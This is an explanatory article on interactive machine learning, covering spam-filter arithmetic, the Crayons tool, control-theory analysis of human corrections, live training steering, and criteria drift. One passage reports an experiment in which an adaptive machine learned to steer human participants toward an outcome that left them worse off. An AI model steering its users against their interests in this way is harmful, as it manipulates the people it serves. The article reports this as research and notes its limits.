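# Interactive machine learning: how people steer a model toward the behaviour they want

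## What interactive machine learning is

In interactive machine learning, a person builds or adjusts a machine-learning model by making a small change, looking at what the model does, and making the next change. The change can be a new label on an example, a different setting, or a reward for a good action. One round takes seconds or minutes. The person often has no training in machine learning but knows the subject well, as a biologist knows cells. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, call this a tight "set-and-check" loop, in which the user gives the system some information, the model changes a little, and the user compares the change with what they wanted.

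### The parts of a spam filter

A spam filter is a *model*: a mathematical rule that takes an input, here an email, and returns an output, here the probability that the email is spam. The rule works on *features*, which are measurable properties of the input. Suppose there are three: whether the word "prize" appears (1 or 0), whether the sender is in the user's address book (1 or 0), and how many links the email contains. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a fixed starting number:

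score = −1.0 + 2.0 × (prize) − 3.0 × (known sender) + 0.5 × (links)

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. An email from a stranger with the word "prize" and two links scores 2.0, which gives a probability of 88%. The same email from a friend in the address book scores −1.0, which gives 27%.

The four numbers in the rule are the model's *parameters*. A training program finds them by searching for the values that make the *loss* small. The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are on the *training data*, a collection of emails that people have already labelled as spam or as wanted. In a common version, the loss for each email is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the stranger's email is spam, its loss is −ln 0.881, or 0.13. If it is a newsletter that the user signed up for, its loss is −ln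 0.119, or 2.13.

The filter moves an email to the junk folder if its probability of being junk is above a *decision threshold*. With the same model parameters, the stranger's email goes to junk if the threshold is 50% but stays in the inbox if it is 90%.

Someone who trains the filter on 800 labelled emails and counts its mistakes on the same 800 learns little about how well it will handle new mail, because training fitted the parameters to those emails. A *held-out test* sets aside other emails, say 200, and uses them only to judge the result. Ten mistakes among the 200 give an error rate of 5%. The test is no longer useful once someone looks at those 200 emails during development and uses them to correct the filter.

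### Long cycles and short ones

In the traditional workflow, one person wants the filter and another, a practitioner, builds it. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) describe how practitioners collect data, select features, choose an algorithm, tune its settings and assess the result, which often sends them back to an earlier step. The eventual users supply data, answer questions about their field and comment on the model, mostly through the practitioners. Because practitioners change several things in each cycle, the new model may behave very differently from the last one, and it is hard to tell which change had which effect.

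Their example is a project in which Caruana and his collaborators helped biochemists group proteins by structure, as a step toward a taxonomy. Grouping data without any labels to start from is called clustering. The practitioners computed a clustering and took it to a meeting, where the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together, or that a cluster was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the clustering parameters to respect the objections and brought new clusters to the next meeting. An earlier draft by Amershi and colleagues dates the start of the work to 1998 and adds that the biochemists could put their knowledge into the model only through the practitioners. Caruana's group, frustrated, went on to write algorithms that let a person add constraints like the biochemists' and inspect many alternative clusterings in a single sitting. The story, which comes from a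 talk the project lead gave in 2013, illustrates why people would want short cycles, but the article gives no timings to show how much time they save.

Amershi and colleagues define the interactive update as *rapid*, meaning the model changes immediately in response to the person's input; *focused*, meaning only a particular aspect of the model changes; and *incremental*, meaning each change is small.

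Suppose the spam filter's user moves the stranger's email out of the junk folder because it was a newsletter. A training step on that one email moves each parameter by a tenth of the slope of the loss. The weight on "prize" goes from 2.0 to 1.91, the weight on links from 0.5 to 0.32, and the starting number from −1.0 to −1.09. The weight on known senders doesn't change, since this sender was unknown. The newsletter's spam probability falls from 88% to 81%. With a threshold of 50% it would still go to junk, but the user sees this at once and can correct it again. The friend's email also falls, from 27% to 18%, because the two emails share the weights on "prize" and links. An update that changes only a few parameters can still affect how the model treats other emails, which is one reason to check its behaviour after every step.

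The earlier draft adds the condition that the person must be trying to improve the model, which the published article leaves implicit. Under this condition, someone who presses "dislike" on a film to get better recommendations is doing interactive machine learning, but someone whose clicks a website silently records is not, even if the site adapts just as fast.

Interactive machine learning differs from ordinary training in how the user arrives at the inputs. Dudley and Kristensson point out that an ordinary training program could reproduce the final model's behaviour if it were given all the user's inputs in one batch. But the user would not have known which inputs to give without watching the model go wrong. On their account, interaction is useful when the user's aim is still imprecise, or when nobody can obtain the labels beforehand.

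### Crayons

The phrase "interactive machine learning" was in print by 2000, when Ware, Frank and colleagues published *Interactive machine learning*, a paper about letting users build classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes. Ware's *userClassifier* describes software of this kind, in which the user draws polygons around groups of points on a scatter plot of the data. Each polygon becomes a split in a decision tree, a classifier made up of successive yes-or-no questions.

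The term "interactive machine learning" entered human-computer interaction, the study of how people work with software, with a program called Crayons. Fails and Olsen presented it in 2003 in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*. It was for designers who wanted software to react to what a camera sees, such as a hand over a desk or a laser spot on a wall. Each such interface needs a classifier that picks out the relevant pixels, and Fails and Olsen said that adjusting one by hand could take weeks or months. Crayons let designers create the classifier by painting instead of programming.

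To make a hand tracker, the designer loads some photographs and defines two "crayons", Skin and Background, each with its own colour. The designer paints a few strokes of Skin over the hand and a few of Background over the table. Every pixel under a stroke becomes a labelled training example. Crayons then builds a classifier from these examples and overlays the photograph with a translucent tint showing the predicted class of every pixel. The designer looks for places with the wrong tint, paints the right class there, and asks for a new classifier. When the first photograph looks right, the designer moves to the next one.

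In the sequence that Fails and Olsen illustrate, the first classifier labels too much of the hand as background, so the designer paints more skin. The second classifier finds most of the hand but labels some of the background as skin, which another round of painting corrects. The updates are rapid and the painting is focused on the trouble spots, but the model changes more than "incremental" suggests. Updates can therefore be rapid, focused and incremental to different degrees.

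Fails and Olsen chose an algorithm that trains quickly because they wanted the loop to produce a new classifier within one to three seconds, from as many as 200,000 painted pixels with about 150 features each. They judged neural networks far too slow to train and chose decision trees, which discard useless features during training. For every feature, a tree-building program must find a value at which to split the examples. An exhaustive search takes too long, so Crayons considered only the middle 20% of the values. Fails and Olsen accepted a classifier with less learning ability because the designer could correct it more quickly. Crayons hid the features, about 175 per pixel in the finished prototype, from its users because they had no training in machine learning. Tools for experts expose much more.

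For the evaluation, Fails and Olsen classified every pixel of a set of training images by hand. Five briefly trained users then worked on four tasks, continuing each one until the classifier agreed with the hand classification on 98% of pixels.

| Task | Fastest (min:sec) | Slowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3:28 | 7:00 | 5:20 |
| Paper cards on a table | 1:25 | 3:35 | 2:30 |
| Robot car on a carpet | 0:27 | 1:28 | 1:02 |
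| Laser spot | 0:11 | 1:56 | 0:39 |

Users who painted a little in each round finished sooner than those who painted laboriously between rounds. Four of the five users said they had mainly watched which parts the classifier got right and wrong.

These times are impressive, but they come with large qualifications. Fails and Olsen estimate a gain of at least three orders of magnitude over hand programming, but they report no times for programmers and concede that five users are too few for statistical significance. They also measured the 98% agreement on the same images the users painted to train the classifier, not on held-out images. This fits their stated aim, which was to build a classifier that quickly reflects the designer's intent in concrete examples, not one that predicts that intent in new situations. A 98% threshold is also easy to meet when the object is small. An image had about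 77,000 pixels, and 2% of that is a square of roughly 39 by 39 pixels. If the laser spot was smaller than that, a classifier that labelled every pixel as background would have met the threshold.

A separate experiment suggests that faster training can make the whole task take longer. *Interactive machine learning* (2003), the other Crayons paper of that year, compared two training algorithms, and Sporring (2026) reviews the results in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*. Ten participants, in two groups that used the algorithms in opposite orders, worked until their classifier exceeded 97.5% agreement with a reference classifier. On the skin task, the algorithm that generalized better but took longer over each fit needed 3:06 minutes on average in one group and 3:51 in the other. The faster-fitting algorithm needed 10:35 and 10:26. The differences shrank on simpler tasks, and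 in one group the faster-fitting algorithm was slightly quicker on the paper-card task. The paper reports no significance tests, but a roughly threefold difference in both groups is hard to dismiss. The likely reason is that better generalization from each correction reduced the number of rounds by enough to outweigh the extra length of each round.

### Who chooses the next example

In Crayons, only the user chose the pixels, whereas in other methods the program chooses them. The names of these other methods are easy to confuse.

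In *active learning*, the model being trained chooses which examples a person must label. The aim is to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) describes the usual form, in which a selection rule picks one case per round from an unlabelled pool for labelling. A common rule picks the case about which the model is most uncertain, so a spam filter would choose an email it rates 51% likely to be spam before one it rates 99% likely.

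In *machine teaching*, a person who already knows a concept chooses the examples, or their order, so that the learner acquires it. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) describes the human's main job as designing an optimal training set. Suppose a teacher wants the filter to junk any stranger's email with three or more links. An email with two links, labelled wanted, and one with three, labelled spam, mark the boundary exactly. A random sample may need many emails before it contains that pair. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) covers the iterative version, in which the teacher picks each example based on the learner's current performance. In certain cases, all-knowing teachers do exponentially better than random choice, though real people often depart from the optimal strategy. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) uses the term more loosely, for work on making human teachers more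 effective with software engineering practices such as version control.

In interactive machine learning, either the person or the program can choose what to label. It requires the model to update in small steps and the person to see each result and use it to guide the next step. The thesis *Guided Interactive Machine Learning* combines the two approaches by testing seven active-learning techniques within Crayons, which gave its users no guidance on which pixels to label or when to stop. Sporring recommends asking about each choice separately instead of classifying a whole system. For example, a program may select the image while the person decides where on it to paint.

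Papers differ on how the three relate. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) treats them as separate categories, according to who controls the learning. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, count active learning as perhaps the best-known form of interactive machine learning. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, reverse the relation and call interactive machine learning "an active machine learning technique". Asking who chooses the next example clears up most of the confusion. A service that picks 10,000 images, sends them to paid labellers and retrains overnight uses active learning, but it is not interactive in the sense of Amershi and colleagues.

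### Signals and corrections

Users can correct a model's *examples* by relabelling an email or adding a new one, as the Crayons user did with paint. They can also correct the model's *reasons*. If a filter shows that the word "prize" drove its decision, the user can tell it that the word is irrelevant. Users can also change the model's *parameters* directly, by setting a weight or moving the threshold. These last two kinds of correction can overlap. Teso and colleagues describe an email classifier that shows the words behind each decision and lets the user correct those reasons by adjusting the words' weights.

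*Rewards* are the fourth. A program acts, a person scores the action, and the program learns to act in ways that score higher. A reward carries less information than a label when there are many possible actions. If a user gives an email assistant's draft reply two stars out of five, the rating does not specify what a better reply would have been. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward method used on large language models, as interactive machine learning. That stretches the term when a company gathers ratings in bulk and the raters never see how their ratings changed the model.

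The word "feedback" is ambiguous in all four cases because it can refer to information going in either direction between the model and the person. Fails and Olsen use it for the tint that Crayons lays over the photograph, which goes from the model to the person. Amershi and colleagues use it for what people give to learners, which goes the other way. To avoid this confusion, a *signal* here means anything that the model or its interface shows the person, such as a prediction, an error rate or an explanation. A *correction* means anything that the person changes in response. In control theory, with the person as the controller steering the model, "feedback" refers to the signal, whereas in machine-learning papers "human feedback" nearly always refers to the correction.

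The *target* is the behaviour the person wants from the model, and the *error* is the difference between the target and the model's measured behaviour. For the hand tracker, the target was a correct class for every pixel, the signal was the tint, and each brushstroke was a correction. Users in the first Crayons study stopped when the error was down to 2% of pixels. They could stop at that figure only because Fails and Olsen had specified the correct class for every pixel in advance.

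## The person as controller: step size, delay and noise

A Crayons user who repaints until only 2% of the pixels are wrong acts as a *controller* in the engineering sense. A controller compares a measurement with a desired value and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Control theory, the mathematics of such loops, can predict when repeated corrections bring a model to its target and when they drive it further away.

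### Interaction as control

Hornbæk and Oulasvirta (2017), in *What Is Interaction?*, distinguish seven ways in which researchers have understood the interaction between people and computers, among them dialogue, tool use and control. In the control view, a user has a goal state, the *reference*, and looks at *feedback* about the current state of the computer. The user then produces output, which Hornbæk and Oulasvirta call *feedforward*, to reduce the error between the two. For someone steering a machine-learning model, the reference is the target, the feedback is the signal and the feedforward is the correction. (Interaction designers also use "feedforward" for something quite different, a preview of what an action will do.)

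On this view, interaction is good when the error shrinks quickly (*speed of convergence*) and the loop keeps settling near the target even when the readings are noisy or the user is unsure how the system will respond (*stability*). When someone moves a mouse pointer to a button, Fitts's law, a statistical rule, uses the button's distance and width to predict the average time taken. A control model predicts the pointer's speed from moment to moment, including whether it overshoots and how long it takes to settle, so it can help explain why a movement was slow. Hornbæk and Oulasvirta found only a handful of papers on human-computer interaction that apply control theory, although the field uses much of the theory's vocabulary.

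Chromik and Butz (2021), in *Human-XAI Interaction*, applied the seven views to *explanation interfaces*, which they define as all the outputs of an explanation process that the user can directly interact with. In the control view, the interface passes signals from the model to the person, who learns from them how to change the model's parameters or data and so shift its behaviour. The cycle repeats until the model behaves as the person wants. One of the paper's examples is an interface for criminal-justice predictions in which users explore the trade-offs between different kinds of mistake and adjust the model's threshold to match their own view of fairness.

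Chromik and Butz separate "dialogue" from control because dialogue leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, though the two can look similar on the screen. In one example of dialogue, people explore a classifier for university admissions by changing an applicant's details and watching the prediction change. This improved people's understanding of the classifier but took more time. The exploration may still help a later correction, since a person who knows how a model responds can better judge how far to move it.

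Chromik and Butz reviewed 91 publications, and their table lists nine under control and four under dialogue. These counts are only a rough guide to how common each approach is, because the table's rows add up to 68 works and the search covered only human-computer interaction venues. Not all nine contain a complete loop. One of them, Prospector, shows data scientists how a model arrives at its predictions, but they change the model in a separate program.

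### How far to correct

Suppose that 40% of someone's incoming mail is junk, but the spam filter moves 60% of all mail to the junk folder. The error is 20 percentage points. The user raises the decision threshold, checks the new share and adjusts again. The threshold stays where the user left it, so each correction adds to the ones before. If every round removes a share *a* of the current error, the error after the next round is

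e(t+1) = e(t) − a × e(t) = (1 − a) × e(t)

The share *a* is the *loop gain*. Each round multiplies the error by (1 − a), so the error dies out only if the gain is between 0 and 2. A gain of 1 removes the whole error in one round. With a gain of 0.5, an error of 20 points shrinks to 10, 5 and then 2.5. With a gain of 1.5, the user overshoots by less each round, with errors of −10, 5 and then −2.5. With a gain of 2.2, the overshoots grow, with errors of −24, 28.8 and then −34.6. The filter swings between junking far too little and far too much, although every correction was in the right direction.

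A user would only end up with a gain of 2.2 by accident. The user chooses how far to move the threshold, but the effect of that move depends on the model. Suppose the user wants the junk share to fall by 20 points and raises the threshold by 20, expecting a fall of one point for each point on the threshold. If many emails have scores close to the threshold, the share may fall by 30 points instead, which makes the gain 1.5 rather than the intended 1.

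Smaller steps leave more room for misjudging how strongly the model will respond. A user who tries to remove the whole error will still converge if the model responds less than twice as strongly as expected, and one who tries to remove half of it will converge if the response is less than four times as strong. If the guess was right, the smaller step takes a few extra rounds. After one round, the user can use the result to adjust the next correction. If a correction meant to remove 20 points removed 30, the user should divide the next one by 1.5.

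An error that changes sign after each correction means the gain is above 1, and the same thing happens inside the training program. A training step moves each parameter by the slope of the loss times a *learning rate*, which was one tenth in the earlier spam-filter example. If the loss is a parabola, the slope is proportional to the distance from the lowest point, so each step removes a fixed share of that distance. Too high a learning rate makes the parameter jump back and forth across the lowest point. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) describes an AI agent that looked for this pattern in a running job. Its program compared the directions of successive slopes for each group of parameters, using a measure that is negative when the directions are largely opposite. For one group with a negative measure, the agent cut the learning rate to 0.3 times its official value, found the measure still at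 about −0.22, and cut the rate to 0.15 times the official value. Where the measure was slightly positive, the agent raised the learning rate.

### How long to wait

Anyone who has used an unfamiliar shower knows what delay does to a control loop. The water is cold, so the person turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further, and gets scalded when the hot water arrives. A user steering a model has the same problem if the latest figures describe the model as it was before the last correction. With a delay of one round, the loop becomes

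e(t+1) = e(t) − a × e(t−1)

Suppose again that the error starts at 20 points and that the first, outdated reading also shows 20. With a gain of 0.5, the error runs 10, 0, −5, −5, −2.5, 0. It reaches zero after two rounds, but the user still sees the earlier reading of 10 and takes off another 5 points. With a gain of 1, which would have removed the error in one round without the delay, the error runs 0, −20, −20, 0, 20, 20 and repeats this cycle forever. With a gain of 1.5, it runs −10, −40, −25, 35, and the swings keep growing.

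We can find the exact limit by looking for solutions in which every round multiplies the error by the same number z. Putting e(t) = zᵗ into the equation gives z² − z + a = 0, whose two solutions multiply to *a*. When *a* is above 1/4, the solutions are a pair of complex numbers of equal size, so each has size √a and the error overshoots zero and swings around it. The swings shrink only if √a is below 1. One round of delay therefore lowers the upper limit on the gain *a* from 2 to 1, and two rounds lower it to about 0.62.

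Users can avoid this problem by waiting to see the effect of one correction before making the next. If the user of the delayed filter skips every second round, each correction acts on an up-to-date reading, and the process is again stable for gains below 2. A gain of 0.5 then reduces the error to 10 after one round, 5 after three and 2.5 after five, with no overshoot. A user who can't wait should make smaller corrections.

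Delay is harmful when corrections continue before the effects of earlier ones have appeared. A long round doesn't necessarily cause this problem. In the Crayons comparison in which the slower-training algorithm finished the skin task sooner, users waited longer for each new classifier but could still see what their last strokes had done before painting again. *AI Training Manager* (2026) describes a system that does have the problem. A language model supervises a training run and changes settings such as the learning rate, but training continues while it reasons. By the time it has chosen an action, the run has moved past the state on which the choice was based. The system limits the damage by allowing only a fixed set of actions and checking each one with ordinary code before it takes effect.

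Some systems also take time to settle after a change. *Human-in-the-loop* (2025) develops a controller that improves a system using a person's stated preferences and accounts for this settling time. It also analyses how the stability of the whole loop depends on how quickly the system settles.

### How many cases to check

Another user's mail is 20% junk, and the filter already moves the right share. To check, the user counts the junked emails among the latest 50. The expected count is 10, but chance alone will often produce 7 (14%) or 13 (26%). The standard error, the typical size of this chance deviation, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. A user who counts 13 and corrects the whole apparent error of 6 points will reduce the share of mail the filter junks from the correct 20% to 14%.

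To see what this does over many rounds, let n(t) be the chance deviation in round t, with variance s². The user corrects the measured error, e(t) + n(t), so

e(t+1) = (1 − a) × e(t) − a × n(t)

If each round uses fresh cases, the two terms are independent and their variances add. Once the loop has settled, the error has the same variance V from one round to the next, so V = (1 − a)²V + a²s². Solving for V gives

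V = a × s² / (2 − a)

The loop never settles on the target but keeps fluctuating around it, by an amount that grows with the gain. The table shows this spread alongside the number of rounds the loop would need, without noise, to reduce an error of 20 points to less than 1. The spread is the standard deviation of the remaining error, the square root of V.

| Loop gain | Rounds to get from 20 points to under 1 | Spread, 50 cases a round | Spread, 200 cases a round |
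|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 1.5 | 5 | 9.8 points | 4.9 points |

A gain of 1.5 corrects an error no faster than a gain of 0.5 and leaves three times the spread, so there is no reason to overshoot deliberately. When the gain is below 1, smaller corrections take more rounds but average out more of the noise. Checking more cases also reduces the spread, but halving it takes four times as many. As a rule of thumb, an apparent error smaller than twice the standard error is a poor reason to make a correction. With 50 cases and a rate near 20%, that threshold is about 11 percentage points. Acting on a 5-point error takes about 256 cases.

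Reusing the same 50 emails in every round makes the readings look steadier than they are, because the deviation n is the same each time. The loop then settles on a filter that is right for those 50 emails but typically off by about 5.7 points for the rest of the mail.

It is better to start with large corrections and make them smaller as the error approaches the size of the noise. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the error after each round is the average of all the chance deviations so far, with its sign reversed. After ten rounds of 50 fresh cases, the spread of this error is 1.8 points, the same as from a single check of 500 cases. This works only if the target and the model's response stay the same, because the late corrections are too small to keep up with a change.

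The decisions of another agent in *Reactive Optimizers* show why patience matters. At update 2,750 of a training run, it had formed a provisional view on whether 1.5 or 2 times the original learning rate was better. It then ran an A-B-A test, using one rate for a few hundred updates, switching to the other, and switching back. Returning to the first rate helps to separate the effect of the change from the general fall in the loss during training. The test contradicted the provisional view, and the agent used the doubled rate from update 3,100. A single test like this can also mislead, but it is much better evidence than a glance at a noisy curve.

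### Interactive Training

Engineers who train neural networks usually choose the settings beforehand and watch the run. If something goes wrong, they stop it, change the settings and start again. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) presents open-source software that lets a person or an AI agent change the run while it continues.

The software has three parts. A *dashboard* plots the loss and other measurements and has controls for changing the run. An *interactive trainer* trains the model with a modified version of a widely used training program from the company Hugging Face. A *control server* passes messages between them. When the user enters a new learning rate, the dashboard sends a command to the server, which queues it, and the trainer applies it at the next available training step. After each step, the trainer sends new measurements to the dashboard through the server.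 The software therefore adds little delay, though the effect of a command on the loss may take many more steps to appear.

Besides the learning rate, users can change the training data, reset parts of the network, pause the run or trigger an evaluation. They can also go back to a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of an earlier state, and continue from there on a new branch with its own history. In the simple loop, the only way to fix a bad correction is to make another one. *LLMZero* (2026) gives the same option to an AI agent, which reads the training curves, proposes changes to several settings at once and chooses which checkpoint to resume from.

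In one of three case studies reported by Zhang and colleagues, a human expert steered the further training of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a text collection, Wikitext-2. The comparison run started with a learning rate of 0.00001 and lowered it linearly to zero. The expert could change the rate at any time, and reduced it on seeing the training loss oscillate. In terms of the loop arithmetic, the inner loop's gain was too high and the expert lowered it. The steered run reached a lower loss than the comparison run on *validation data*, which is text kept out of training and used to monitor progress.

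The next study replaced the expert with o4-mini, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers deliberately started with a learning rate of 0.005, 500 times the starting rate of the earlier comparison run. The agent received the history of the learning rate and of the training and validation losses, and had to answer "Double", "Half" or "Same". It lowered the rate and the run recovered. Limiting the agent to these three answers guards against overly large corrections, but it also sets a minimum recovery time, because getting from 0.005 to about 0.00001 takes nine halvings.

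The last study concerned NeuralOS, a model that imitates an operating system by predicting the next screen image from the user's mouse and keyboard input. Its developers trained it for two months on scripted sessions before putting it online. Over 14 days they collected 746 sequences from real visitors, added them to the ongoing training run, and updated the public version while training continued. Before this, attempts to open Firefox usually failed, partly because Firefox often appears more than 40 frames after the click. Afterwards they typically succeeded, and the model also improved at creating folders. The developers were doing interactive machine learning in the sense of Amershi and colleagues, while the visitors were only using the system.

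The studies show that the software works and that people and agents can use it to improve a run, but they are too few and too small to show that live steering beats good planning. The GPT-2 study compares one expert with one fixed schedule, and Zhang and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor a search for the best fixed schedule. The AI agent was compared only with a run that the researchers had set up to fail, and a simple automatic rule that halves the learning rate whenever the loss stops falling might have done just as well. The evidence for NeuralOS is a set of before-and-after examples without success rates. The improvement may have come entirely from the new data, in which case ordinary retraining on the same 746 sequences would have worked equally well.

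The software could help settle part of this, because it records every command and can replay them. Someone could replay the expert's learning rates in several fresh runs, with nobody watching. If those runs did as well as newly steered ones, the expert had found a good schedule, and reacting to that particular run mattered little. Zhang and colleagues offer replay to address a different worry, that two experts will steer the same run differently and get different results. They also point out that supposedly fixed training already involves many interventions. Meta's OPT language model needed at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures, and its developers picked checkpoints by hand when the loss diverged.

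### Where the comparison strains

Control theory, as Hornbæk and Oulasvirta present it, assumes that interaction is continuous and plays out over seconds. *Introduction to interaction* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) likewise describes control as a user moving their body continuously, and contrasts it with dialogue, which proceeds in turns. By that standard, labelling some emails and waiting for a new model looks more like dialogue. This is mostly a difference in wording, since the equations above already count in rounds. But working in turns does make overshoot possible in the simple loop, because the user commits to a whole correction before seeing any of its effect. A controller that responded instantly and continuously would approach the target without overshooting, however strongly it reacted.

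A harder problem is that the simple loop describes the model with a single number. A filter that junks 40% of mail may be junking the wrong messages, and two filters with the same error can respond differently to the same correction. *When control meets large language models* (2026) reviews attempts to treat language models as systems with an internal state. This work concerns *controllability*, whether inputs can move the state to where someone wants it, and *observability*, whether the outputs reveal what the state is. Zhang and colleagues suggest extra signals for the same reason, such as a measure that would detect "dead" neurons, units that have stopped responding to differences between inputs. The loss curve can look healthy for some time while this fault develops.

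Several behaviours can also depend on the same parameters, as when correcting the newsletter changed the score of the friend's email. Corrections that are safe separately can then be unstable together. Suppose two people each steer one behaviour of a model with a gain of 1.2. Working alone, either person would bring an error of 20 points to −4 and then to 0.8. But suppose each correction also moves the other behaviour by 80% as much. If both errors start at 20 points, each falls by 1.2 × (20 + 0.8 × 20), or 43.2 points, to −23.2. The next round takes both to 26.9, and the swings keep growing. The two people would do better to take turns or make smaller corrections.

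The person also learns, and this can change where the loop settles. In the simple loop, the gain affects whether the error shrinks and how quickly, but every stable gain leads to the same place. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, found that when both sides adapt, the outcome can depend on how fast the machine does so. Twenty people moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their own action and on a hidden action by a machine, which was adjusting its action to reduce its own loss function. When the machine adapted slowly, the two settled at a point where neither could do better by changing alone. When it adapted fast, it followed the person's moves so closely that the person was in effect choosing for both, and they settled at a different point, where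 the bar was shorter.

In a later experiment with another 20 people, the machine tried slightly different rules for responding to their actions, measured which one lowered its own cost function, and adjusted its rule in that direction. Over repeated trials, this moved people to the outcome the machine was set to favour and left them worse off, even though each person was responding sensibly to the bar in front of them. The experiments show that a machine can steer the person using it, but they were artificial games with conflicting goals, so they don't show that a spam filter will steer its user.

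In brain–machine interfaces, which turn brain activity into movements of a cursor or robotic arm, the user learns to produce useful signals while an algorithm learns to interpret them. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that completely retraining the algorithm every day disrupts the user's learning, whereas occasional adjustment lets skill build up much as it does with a fixed algorithm. The review also cites models in which the system becomes unstable if the user's and algorithm's learning rates are badly matched. The match may not need to be exact, because a fairly broad range of interface learning rates worked well for a given user in the simulations in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* (De Santis, 2021). Someone steering a classifier faces a milder version of the same problem, because a big update can make what they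 have learned about the model's responses out of date.

What the user wants can also change. A thermostat receives its setting from outside, and Hornbæk and Oulasvirta point out that the control view, like most of the others, takes the user's intentions as given before the interaction starts. If the target drifts by 2 points a round, a loop with a gain of 0.5 stays 4 points behind it, however many rounds follow.

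## Stating the desired behaviour and checking that it can be reached

A junk share of 40% is an easy target to state because anyone can count emails. Most goals for a model are vaguer. If a shop wants its support assistant to be "brief but complete", it can't yet measure how far the assistant's replies are from that goal, and two of its staff may disagree about whether a given reply meets it.

### From a wish to a target

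The shop wants replies that are brief and complete, and each property needs a measurement. The staff can measure brevity by counting words. To measure completeness, they can list the facts a customer needs for each common question and calculate the share of those facts that the reply contains. For example, someone returning a kettle needs to know the 30-day limit, the order number to quote, where to print the label, and when the refund will arrive.

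Each measurement needs an acceptable range. A single figure, such as exactly 60 words, would make the staff spend rounds correcting differences that no customer would notice. An upper limit is closer to what they want, but a fixed limit of 90 words makes it hard to include every fact when a question needs ten. The staff could instead allow 30 words plus 15 for each required fact, which gives 90 words for the kettle question and 180 for the one that needs ten facts. They also have to decide how often replies may fall short, and might require that 95 in 100 contain every fact and stay within the limit.

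Example cases show what the wording means, and the most useful ones are close to the boundary between passing and failing. An 85-word reply with all four facts passes. The same reply without the refund date fails, although it is shorter. The staff must decide whether a reply that promises the refund "soon" passes, and they may fail it because the customer can't plan around it. Such cases also test the measurement. A program that only searches for the word "refund" would pass the vague reply, so it doesn't measure what the staff mean by complete.

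The last part of the target is a list of properties that must not change. In the earlier example, correcting one email changed the score of another, and shortening an assistant's replies can have similar side effects. The assistant might drop the warning against posting damaged batteries, or stop passing angry customers to a person. Before they start, the staff should record how often the assistant gets these things right, then check again after each round. These properties need a tolerance too, since a rate measured on a small sample varies by chance.

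### Why the target moves

Even a careful specification usually changes during the work, because people find out what they want by looking at cases. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this *concept evolution*. The labeller's idea of a class changes during labelling, so later labels contradict earlier ones. For example, someone sorting web pages by whether they are about cats may decide one way on a page about lions and the other way on the next.

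*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), a talk that covers this work, reports that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, each expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed the labels on about 37 pages. A model that perfectly reproduced an expert's first labels would therefore score only about 82% on average against the same expert's second set.

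Careless slips could explain some of the changes, but slips should turn "yes" into "no" about as often as "no" into "yes". A test found a significant imbalance for six of the nine experts, so their idea of the class had probably shifted. The other three may have shifted as well, because the test would not detect an expert who became stricter about lions and equally more lenient about cat posters.

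Kulesza and colleagues' remedy, *structured labelling*, lets people sort items into named groups within each class. The labeller puts the lion pages in a group called "Lions" and can later move the whole group from "cat" to "not cat", or merge and split groups. An assisted version recommends a group for each new page and shows similar pages. Amershi reports that people revised their labels more with the structured tools, labelled more consistently, and preferred them to ordinary labelling. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.04), but p-values don't measure the size of the gain. The extra revisions are a good sign here, because they mean that people went back and applied a new decision to old items.

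Later work has studied the same problem with several labellers. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, point out that crowdworkers given incomplete or ambiguous guidelines interpret a concept differently, and that screening out poor workers doesn't solve this. Park (2024) tested DynamicLabels, a tool that lets practitioners revise a set of labels using feedback from a crowd, with 16 people. The feedback helped them notice conflicts and edge cases. Both studies make the mechanism more plausible, but neither replicated the four-week comparison, so they don't confirm the 81.7% figure.

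### Criteria that form during grading

When people judge the output of a language model, the questions they are answering can change, unlike when they label web pages. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* with EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks. A language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several candidate checks for each one. Each check is either code or a prompt for another language model to grade the output. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with the user's marks.

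Nine practitioners who had built products with language models each spent up to 40 minutes with the tool. They worked with 100 tweets from which a model had extracted up to three well-known entities, with a sentence about each. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

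Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and describe it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Others found that a criterion they had thought was clear had two meanings. All nine participants wanted no hashtags in the output. For one, this meant the model should not extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted Nike without the symbol. Both received the same check, which looked for the "#" character and matched only the second person's grades.

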